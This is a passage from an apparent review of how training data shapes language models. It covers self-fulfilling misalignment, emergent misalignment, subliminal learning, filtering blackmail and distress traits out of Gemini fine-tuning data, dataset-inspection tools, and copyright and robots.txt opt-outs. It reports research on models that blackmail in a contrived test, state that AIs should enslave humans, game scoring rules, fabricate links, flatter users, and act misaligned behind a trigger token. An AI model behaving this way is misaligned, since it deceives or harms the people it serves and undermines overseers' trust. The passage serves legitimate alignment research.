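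Later training is the most likely explanation for the rest. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers, regardless of what those answers implied about the model's character. In Minder and colleagues' work, the benefit in the dilemmas depended on post-training that matched the comments. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by changing the type of reinforcement learning while keeping the documents and tests the same.

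*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from AI Futures Project, is more sceptical. The group, which writes scenarios about dangerous AI, accepts that the effect can happen but thinks it usually requires text that is extremely prominent in training, with little or no post-training to counteract it. OpenAI's results fit this view better than Anthropic's do. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that the method isn't a solution for every case. It plans to put midtrained models through the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for agents, to see how much of the benefit remains.

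Reinforcement learning can also teach good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial traits. The models also improved on dozens of tests outside the training topics, and the improvements held up under adversarial pressure. A developer who already trains this way may gain less from adding documents about AI systems.

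### What a model would lose without writing on AI risk

If portrayals of bad AIs do harm, developers could remove them from the training data, and the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* behaved better than the unfiltered one. The main objection is that developers and governments want models to help them study the risks of AI, and a model that has never encountered the idea of a deceptive AI would be poor at finding flaws in a plan to supervise one. It might also be worse at judging its own behaviour. During training, models sometimes find ways to get a reward without doing the task, and a model that had read nothing about this would have less reason to think its developers would object.

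The experiments have not measured this loss. The filtered model scored an average of only one point lower than the unfiltered model on general tests, but those tests cover subjects such as school science and mathematics, and none covers AI safety.

Training on material about AI risk can also do harm. According to *Selective Generalization*, Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 noted that training on AI-safety data had made the model less aligned. But any one author has a tiny effect. AI Futures Project says its own scenarios add very little to the thousands of stories that already exist, and a comment under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* makes the same point about authors who consider censoring themselves. Developers have much more influence because they decide how often a model trains on each kind of text.

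Tice and colleagues would still filter some technical material. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models' reasoning could help a model tell when someone is watching. Such details are precise and rare, like the biology in *Deep Ignorance*, so filtering is more likely to work on them than on the general idea that an AI might rebel. For other text, Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples and putting accounts of misalignment in a more helpful context.

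Filtering also can't add what the corpus lacks. Marks and colleagues list traits that suit an AI assistant but rarely appear in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off, working alongside many copies of oneself, and having no lasting memory. A model can learn about characters with these traits only if someone writes text that portrays them.

Edward James Young describes another way to keep the knowledge. Researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, which a new token switches on, but are otherwise aligned. The researchers wanted any bad behaviour the model picked up later to stay within that mode. Anyone with an open-weight copy could get around this by inserting the token, just as they could get around tags for toxic text.

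## Choosing the examples that teach an assistant how to behave

Post-training datasets contain thousands or millions of examples, few enough for developers to judge one at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good answer. Preference pairs give a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. If a user asks about a rash, for example, the better answer might list warning signs and the worse one might guess at a diagnosis. A common method for training on these pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

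People or a strong model can grade every example for accuracy and tone. But training on highly graded examples can still have unwanted effects, because the model being trained also learns from features of the answers that nobody meant to reward. For example, if the preferred answers happen to be longer, the model will learn to write longer answers.

### How many demonstrations are enough

An early and influential view was that a model needs very few demonstrations. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly from question-and-answer sites and how-to guides. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that demonstrations mainly show it which style to use.

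A thousand good examples can make a model answer like an assistant, but developers now use far more to make it capable and safe. In a test of 30 sensitive prompts, the LIMA model answered 80% safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 940,000 demonstrations, and the model's average test score kept rising as the team added more, with large gains in mathematics.

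### Estimating what an example will do

Influence-based selection ranks examples by how much they would improve the model on a chosen target. The developer collects a few examples of the target task, such as solved legal questions, and computes the gradient of the model's loss on them. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. If *g* is the gradient for a training example, *t* the gradient for the target and *η* the size of a training step, one step on the example changes the target loss by about

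−*η* (*g* · *t*)

The dot product *g* · *t* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, *t* is (3, 1) and *η* is 0.01. An example with the gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 6, so training on it lowers the target loss by about 0.06. An example with the gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −2, so training on it raises the loss by about 0.02. The developer keeps the examples that lower the loss most.

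Real gradients have billions of entries, so *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compresses them before comparing them. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked highest, from a pool of about 270,000 demonstrations, often worked better than training on the whole pool. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection methods on larger pools, of up to 5.8 million examples, and many of the methods did worse than choosing at random. An influence score also covers only the chosen target, so an example that helps with legal questions may have a bad effect that the score doesn't reflect.

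### Narrow examples with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that a model learns from narrow examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

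In a control experiment, the effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code on purpose, as a referee notes in the *Peer Review File* for the version published in *Nature*. The code is equally insecure in both cases, which suggests that the effect depends on the assistant deceiving the user by hiding the flaws. On the persona selection account, this would be because hidden flaws are more likely to come from a malicious character.

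A careful reviewer could at least have rejected the insecure code. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the demonstrations showed a model gaming the scoring rules of low-stakes tasks. The researchers had removed harmful answers, but the trained model still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The paper also warns that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken earlier safety training. Such experiments therefore need a control model trained on ordinary examples.

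In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their design:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher completes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any completion that refers to cats.
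3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats.

Student models trained this way sometimes acquire the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. It studies only open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

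Some data that seems unrelated may still contain hints. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used ordinary text instead of numbers and screened out the target animal and associated words. A larger model still found references to the animal in 0.29% of the remaining passages, compared with 0.09% in control runs whose teacher had no preference for the animal.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* summarises work in which other researchers passed a teacher model's opinions to models from different families through ordinary question-and-answer data. The opinions transferred even after the researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) wonders whether the researchers' filters missed indirect associations, such as those between London and rain or fish and chips.

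### Removing bad examples from Gemini's fine-tuning data

These experiments gave models a trait on purpose, whereas Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* studied traits that Gemini models already had. It compared released models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both behaved similarly on safety tests, so the fine-tuning demonstrations seemed a good place to intervene. The team doesn't extend this finding to other companies' models, and one commenter suggested that Gemini's later safety training may have been ineffective.

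The obvious step was to delete demonstrations that showed an unwanted trait. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda reported in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits:

- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
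- **Blackmail:** the model blackmails someone in a version of Anthropic's fictional company test.

To find where the traits came from, Engels and Nanda fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, keeping the prompts the same and changing the model that wrote the answers. Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave results similar to those from Olmo's original answers. Negative emotion fell when the Olmo prompts replaced Gemini's own, whichever model wrote the answers.

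The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed date confusion, and doing the reverse produced it. Swapping the answers to the 540 prompts that involved role-play had the same effect on blackmail. But when the researchers deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the traits hardly changed.

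Including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts in the training data was enough to raise the blackmail rate again, even though Olmo's answers made up the rest. The prompts all came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused each one. None had been chosen because it involved blackmail.

Engels and Nanda had started with seven possible explanations. The table shows how the results for date confusion and blackmail bear on each.

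| Explanation | How the trait would survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Some answers show the trait too faintly for the filter to catch | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry the trait | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting parameters |
| Persona from pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini and acts as it has read that Gemini does | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
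| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers suggest an assistant that would have the trait | Mild support, because date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers |
| Gap in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because the traits persisted on Olmo's prompts with Gemini's answers |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts shifts behaviour, even with good answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
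| Fixed in pretraining | The trait appears after any fine-tuning | Unlikely, because other models' answers removed it |

The remaining explanations for these two traits are mild examples and a persona that the model infers from the fine-tuning data. A gap in Gemini's own prompts could still explain negative emotion. If many subsets of the data can each produce a trait, the cause will also be hard to find with influence estimates, because removing a few examples changes almost nothing.

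The researchers acknowledge that replacing an answer is a bigger change than deleting it. A replacement shows the model what to do instead, so it doesn't have to generalise from similar examples as it does after a deletion. The comparison therefore shows only that deleting the examples wasn't enough, and they may still have been harmful. The study is an informal report on one family of models, and its blackmail test is highly contrived.

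### An open replication

Conmy repeated the experiment with open-weight models. The teacher for blackmail was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time in the version of the test he used. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, was trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts.

| Student's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
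| The same, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-9B answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

Another test involved censorship. On subjects such as Tiananmen, Qwen3.5-9B denied documented facts about 44% of the time, compared with about 1% for a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters. Conmy trained the Llama model on Qwen's answers after removing every example that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China, which was only four of the 20,000. The Llama model then denied about 35% of the facts. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%.

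Stricter filtering didn't help much with negative emotion either. Removing 1,988 examples instead of 1,011 lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 10. Conmy also removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models. The student then no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it showed just as much negative emotion. This is further evidence against the explanation that the student adopts a persona it learned in pretraining. Ordinary subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because the teachers and students came from different model families. But traits do not always transfer. A smaller Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers almost never blackmailed.

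In both studies, supplying better answers worked where deletion failed. The refusals added in *Safety Pretraining* and Anthropic's examples of ethical advice had also improved behaviour. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, the next post in Google DeepMind's series, reports that Gemini 3 Flash robustly acquired wanted traits after midtraining on documents about them and then training on conversations that demonstrated them.

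### Inspecting a dataset before training

If deleting examples often fails, it helps to know what a dataset will teach a model before training on it. One tool for this is the persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computes these directions for seven traits by prompting a model to show each trait and to avoid it, then taking the difference between the average activity in the two cases. A developer can run training examples through the model and measure how far the activity they produce lies along each direction.

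*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight of these directions to two collections of training text that taught the same false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two collections on every fact, and that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. According to the paper, the method covers only traits chosen in advance, so it can't flag a problem nobody has anticipated.

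Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published a method that doesn't need such a list. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied it to Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs:

1. They run both answers in each pair through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that are active.
2. They group features that tend to occur together into concepts, and group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts.
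3. Within each group of pairs, they measure how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset.
4. They rank the results and keep those that hold in both halves of the data.

A concept that is common in preferred answers should become more common in the model's own answers. The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much concepts changed (*R*² of 0.9). A version of the method for finding behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt was less accurate (*R*² of 0.58), partly because such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

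The method found several lessons in Dolci that Ai2, the institute that made the dataset, probably did not intend. Some preferred answers complied with dangerous requests because the user had presented them as fiction, and training on Dolci made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes others. The trained model offered more web links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented, and praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The model also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) acknowledges that hardly anyone would think to test for that.

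Bhalla and colleagues could not always fix the problems they found. They restored resistance to harmful requests by reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward. For the invented links, their best method gave a partial but statistically reliable improvement. The improvements for physics flattery and fan fiction could have been due to chance. Deleting the fan-fiction pairs was not enough, possibly because the demonstrations used earlier in training contained even more such stories.

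The method can miss effects that don't show up as a difference in recognisable concepts, so it might overlook a trait that passes through number sequences, although the researchers did not test this. Goodfire sells software based on the method, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

People are poor at predicting how a model will behave from reading its training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers small datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. One dataset contained answers to everyday questions, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. The 21 participants who passed an attention check named the intended behaviour 21% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol named it 57% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many datasets caused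 several behaviours, and when Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct, people scored 63% and the model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The datasets had only about 150 machine-written examples each, and some effects disappeared when the researchers trained a model again. But similar surprises happen in commercial models. Ye and colleagues mention business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem Anthropic discovered only after release. Anthropic left this training component out of Opus 4.8, although it had also covered robustness against adversarial agents, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. The new model was more honest, but *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that it was somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, probably because of the same omission.

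## Permission from the people who made the data

In most countries, copyright covers an original text as soon as its author writes it down, so it covers most of the web. To train a model on a text, a developer has to download it, which makes a copy. Developers, authors and courts disagree about whether this copying needs permission, and about what counts as permission.

### What counts as permission

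People use the word "permission" for four different situations:

- The work is publicly available, so anyone can open the page or download the file.
- The work has a licence, which means that the copyright holder has published terms for copying and reusing it.
- Nobody has opted out. The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it wants to keep away.
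- The author has consented to this use, knowing that a developer would train a model on the work.

The table applies all four to some common cases.

| Case | Publicly available | Licensed | No opt-out | Consent to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blog with no robots.txt rule | Yes | No, unless the blogger adds a licence | Yes | Unknown |
| A novel on a pirate site | Yes, against the author's wishes | No | Perhaps, but the pirate site can't speak for the author | No |
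| Code under an open-source licence | Yes | Yes, often on condition of naming the author | Usually | Unknown |
| A forum post that its author later deleted | Only in old copies | Depends on the forum's terms | Perhaps, since deletion doesn't change robots.txt | Doubtful |

The pirated novel shows that public availability alone is weak evidence of permission. The blog is the most common case and the hardest, because the blogger has neither allowed nor refused training and may never have heard of robots.txt. For the deleted post, the answer changes when the author removes it. A crawl made before then still contains the post, and the developer can't tell from the file that the author has withdrawn it.

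### What an open licence covers

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to build a corpus entirely from works that anyone may reuse. The researchers accepted only public domain and openly licensed works. Public domain works have no copyright because it has expired, the law never granted it (as with documents by US federal employees) or the author gave it up. Open licences let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, so the researchers left out works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

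An open licence is still weaker than consent to training. A programmer who chose one in 2010 probably wasn't thinking of language models. Kandpal and colleagues concede this, but point out that most open licences cover all media and formats, including those not yet invented. Many licences also require credit to the author. A developer can easily give credit when sharing a dataset, but tracing a model's answer back to the texts that influenced it is an unsolved research problem.

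Licence labels can also be wrong. In licence laundering, someone republishes a copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to grant. To avoid this, the researchers used only sources whose labels they trusted to come from the copyright holder, and rejected several popular datasets. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers. A marker may apply only to a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those whose entire content had a Creative Commons licence.

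A dataset's licence can also be mistaken for permission from the people who wrote the documents in it. FineWeb and Dolma both use the ODC-By licence, which covers the collection but not the documents. Each blogger whose page is in FineWeb still holds the copyright to that page. Marin's datasets all come with terms that allow training, but Held is referring to terms set by each dataset's creator. For datasets made from web crawls, the creator is the team that compiled the pages, so the terms don't show that the people who wrote the pages agreed to anything.

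### The argument for consent and payment

The ethical case for asking and paying authors has four premises:

1. Developers gain from the work of the people who wrote the training text.
2. Someone who gains from another person's creative work in this way needs that person's agreement, and should pay if the person asks for money.
3. Most authors have not agreed, since putting a page online isn't agreement to train on it.
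4. Developers can ask, pay or do without.

Few developers would deny the first premise. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying even low wages to the people who wrote pretraining data would cost billions of dollars. In support of the third premise, they note that many websites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, once their owners learned about training. This is good evidence that many owners object, though a website's owner and its authors are often different people.

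Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Students gain from textbooks they borrow, and nobody thinks they need the author's agreement, so defenders of consent have to explain how training differs. One answer is that a company copies millions of works in full and sells a product that competes with them. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI make this argument. The argument applies better to a newspaper, whose readers might ask a chatbot for the news instead, than to someone who posted a repair tip on a forum.

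Some people may also refuse consent even when they are offered payment. A poet may object to any imitation of her style, whatever the fee, while a novelist may be happy to license his books at the right price. If developers had to pay everyone but didn't have to ask permission, only the novelist would be satisfied.

### The arguments for free use

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them. The law professor Matthew Sag supports this view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he wrote to advise the court as an outsider to the case. He calls the training highly transformative, meaning it uses the works for a new purpose, and argues that courts should judge this by what models produce under realistic conditions. On this view, a developer who copies a novel to train a model in how English works has not taken what the novelist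 sells.

This argument is strongest for text that has only a slight effect on a model, and weaker for text the model can reproduce word for word, such as song lyrics that appear on hundreds of sites. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright holders, rejects the argument altogether. It denies that training has a transformative purpose and adds that such a purpose would not decide the matter on its own.

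Another argument for using data without permission is that the public benefits. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search engine partly on a competitor's material, told a court that its use had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Such benefits are a good reason to want the product to exist, but they don't show that authors should bear the cost, since hospitals also benefit the public and still pay their suppliers.

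The practical argument against requiring permission is cost, especially for small developers. Sag contends that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. Suppose a developer divides $1 billion by the token among everyone whose writing is in a 15-trillion-token corpus. A 500-token blog post would earn about 3 cents, and a 120,000-token book would earn $8. Finding the blogger would cost far more than the payment. If training required a licence for every page, only the richest companies could afford to try.

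The Copyright Alliance replies that robust markets for training licences already exist. Sag answers that companies often sign such licences to get access to content or to avoid a lawsuit, so the deals don't prove that a wider market is possible. Both could be partly right. A developer can negotiate with a few hundred publishers that each control a large archive, but not with tens of millions of bloggers. Developers can't license everything, but that is a poor excuse for not licensing books and newspapers.

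### What US courts have decided

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. They decide case by case, usually years after the copying.

Two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered training separately from Anthropic's central library of pirated copies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. He found that training on the books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate sites. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A different judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of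 the more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

The $3,000 was compensation for pirating a book, not a price for training on it, which the judge had already ruled was fair use. A second-hand paperback costs far less, so developers have a strong reason to buy and scan books rather than download them from a pirate site. A novelist whose book is bought this way earns at most the royalty on one copy.

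In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge also ruled for the developer, but for different reasons. According to PayAuthors' case-tracking entry *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use of 13 authors' books highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of any. Authors with better evidence might therefore win. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026 the 13 authors asked the judge for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already given different answers.

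On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court agreed with a lower court that the developer ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that the company adds to judges' opinions in its Westlaw database. ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and passages from opinions that answered it well or badly. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, and the lower court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains for the appeals court that the use was not fair because ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters' own and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

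ROSS's program retrieved passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing of its own, so it is unclear how the ruling applies to chatbots. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed this limit, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost at once. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling makes it risky for developers to train on a competitor's summaries and labels to replace that competitor. It doesn't affect the underlying judicial opinions, which have no copyright.

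Open-source programmers have had less success. In September 2026 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims in *Doe v. GitHub* that a coding model had removed copyright information from their work, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Such claims concern the author's name and the licence terms attached to code, not whether training is fair use.

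Two large cases were still open in November 2026. In one, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause Claude to output them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a late October hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. In New York, a judge is considering about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. Both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and Hendrix counts 56 amicus briefs.

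The rulings so far give developers a reason to avoid pirate libraries and competitors' databases, but none requires them to stop collecting ordinary web pages.

### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. For works online, the holder should reserve it in a machine-readable form. Developers may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Under Article 3, research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the holder objects.

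The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to obey robots.txt, respect paywalls and other technical barriers, and keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. They also agree to take steps against infringing output and to name a contact for complaints.

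In practice, the directive treats the absence of an opt-out as permission. A developer may use the blog that has no robots.txt rule, but not the pirated novel, because access to it isn't lawful. An open-source licence matters less, since developers may also mine code without one unless its owner objects. The directive does little to help the person who deleted a forum post, because a developer may have copied the post while it was still public.

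### How opt-outs work in practice

A website can refuse OpenAI's crawler, which is called GPTBot, by putting two lines in its robots.txt file:

`User-agent: GPTBot`
`Disallow: /`

The first line names the crawler and the second closes the whole site to it. The system dates from the 1990s and depends on crawler operators choosing to obey it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) points out that it was not designed for AI. Website owners have to list every crawler they want to refuse, including those of companies they have never heard of. They also can't use the file to let researchers use their content but not companies.

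Websites block some developers' crawlers more than others. In April 2024, among the largest websites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI's crawler held 25.9% of the tokens. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Many sites that blocked OpenAI thus remained open to Common Crawl, whose archive any developer can download. Websites' terms of service also often forbid what their robots.txt allows. Longpre and colleagues note that most automatic crawlers ignore the terms, although a court might enforce them.

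Most corpora include old crawls, so a new robots.txt rule has little effect unless developers also apply it to pages they already have. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, describes checking which websites now block popular AI crawlers and removing those websites' pages from every crawl since 2013. A newspaper that added a rule in 2023 could therefore withdraw ten years of articles. A blogger who writes on someone else's platform can withdraw posts this way only if the platform blocks the crawlers.

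Removal requests, like those programmers can make to Stack v3, work for individual authors. The removals also take effect for developers who reuse the data if, like Marin, they download each dataset from its original publisher instead of distributing their own copy.

None of these methods removes anything from a finished model, and what that model learned can carry over to later versions. Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, started from the parameters of Apertus 1.0, though its developers again applied opt-outs to old crawls. If a website opted out between the two releases, its pages are missing from the new training data, but the new model may still retain what Apertus 1.0 learned from them.

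### How fast websites closed

Longpre and colleagues, working with the Data Provenance Initiative, measured how many websites had restricted AI crawlers. They studied 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and used the Internet Archive's copies to track each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024. One sample combined the 2,000 largest domains in each corpus, and another contained 10,000 domains chosen at random from those in all three. They counted a token as restricted if its website completely barred at least one of the main AI developers or web archives.

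| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | Mid-2023 or earlier that year | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest websites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Terms of service were stricter still, restricting the use of 45–55% of all tokens in the three corpora. The robots.txt figures could overstate or understate the closure. They count a site as closed even if it refuses only one company, but leave out sites that close only some of their pages.

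The change came soon after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which let websites block them specifically. It affected news, forums and social media most, so a developer who obeys robots.txt will get a larger share of text from shops and organisations and a smaller share from recent journalism. The researchers forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2–4% of all tokens by April 2025, and another 7–11% of tokens from the largest sites.

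Later evidence comes from developers who applied the rules. *Apertus* reports that obeying robots.txt removed more tokens from its English data than from its data in other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules on an image dataset. Removing images covered by an opt-out would shrink the dataset by about 2%, while keeping only images on a strict list of permitted material would shrink it by about 96%.

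### What models trained on permitted data can do

The Common Pile applies the strict rule to text. It contains 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, code and transcripts of more than a million openly licensed YouTube videos. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from a filtered and reweighted version, and did the same with other corpora. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three earlier collections of open text on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, which doesn't require licences, did better on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on MMLU and on the science questions in ARC.

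The model did markedly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and another test of common sense. The researchers think the corpus lacks relevant text, since performance on HellaSwag depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. People rarely publish such text under an open licence. Like FineWeb-Edu's educational filter, the strict rule has the side effect of making the model better at school subjects than at everyday knowledge.

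The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, and compared them with models of the same size trained on about as many tokens of unlicensed text. The table also lists the Apertus models, whose training data follows the looser opt-out rule but excludes material with restrictive licences.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 7 billion | 1 trillion | Better than similar models on over half of the tests, and far better at code |
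| Comma v0.1-2T | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Competitive with Llama 2 7B and similar models |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion, then about 4 trillion | Leads fully open models of its class on knowledge and following instructions |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion, then about 2 trillion | Better than Apertus 1.0 on nearly every test |

The Comma results show that openly licensed text can match the unlicensed text of 2023 and 2024 token for token, but there is much less of it. The 1-trillion-token run repeated some sources six times, and the 2-trillion-token run repeated some up to 16 times. Recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to Held. Stretching Comma's mixture to 15 trillion would mean repeating those sources about 90 times. Under the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, this would be worth only about as much as fresh text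 16 times the size of those sources. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

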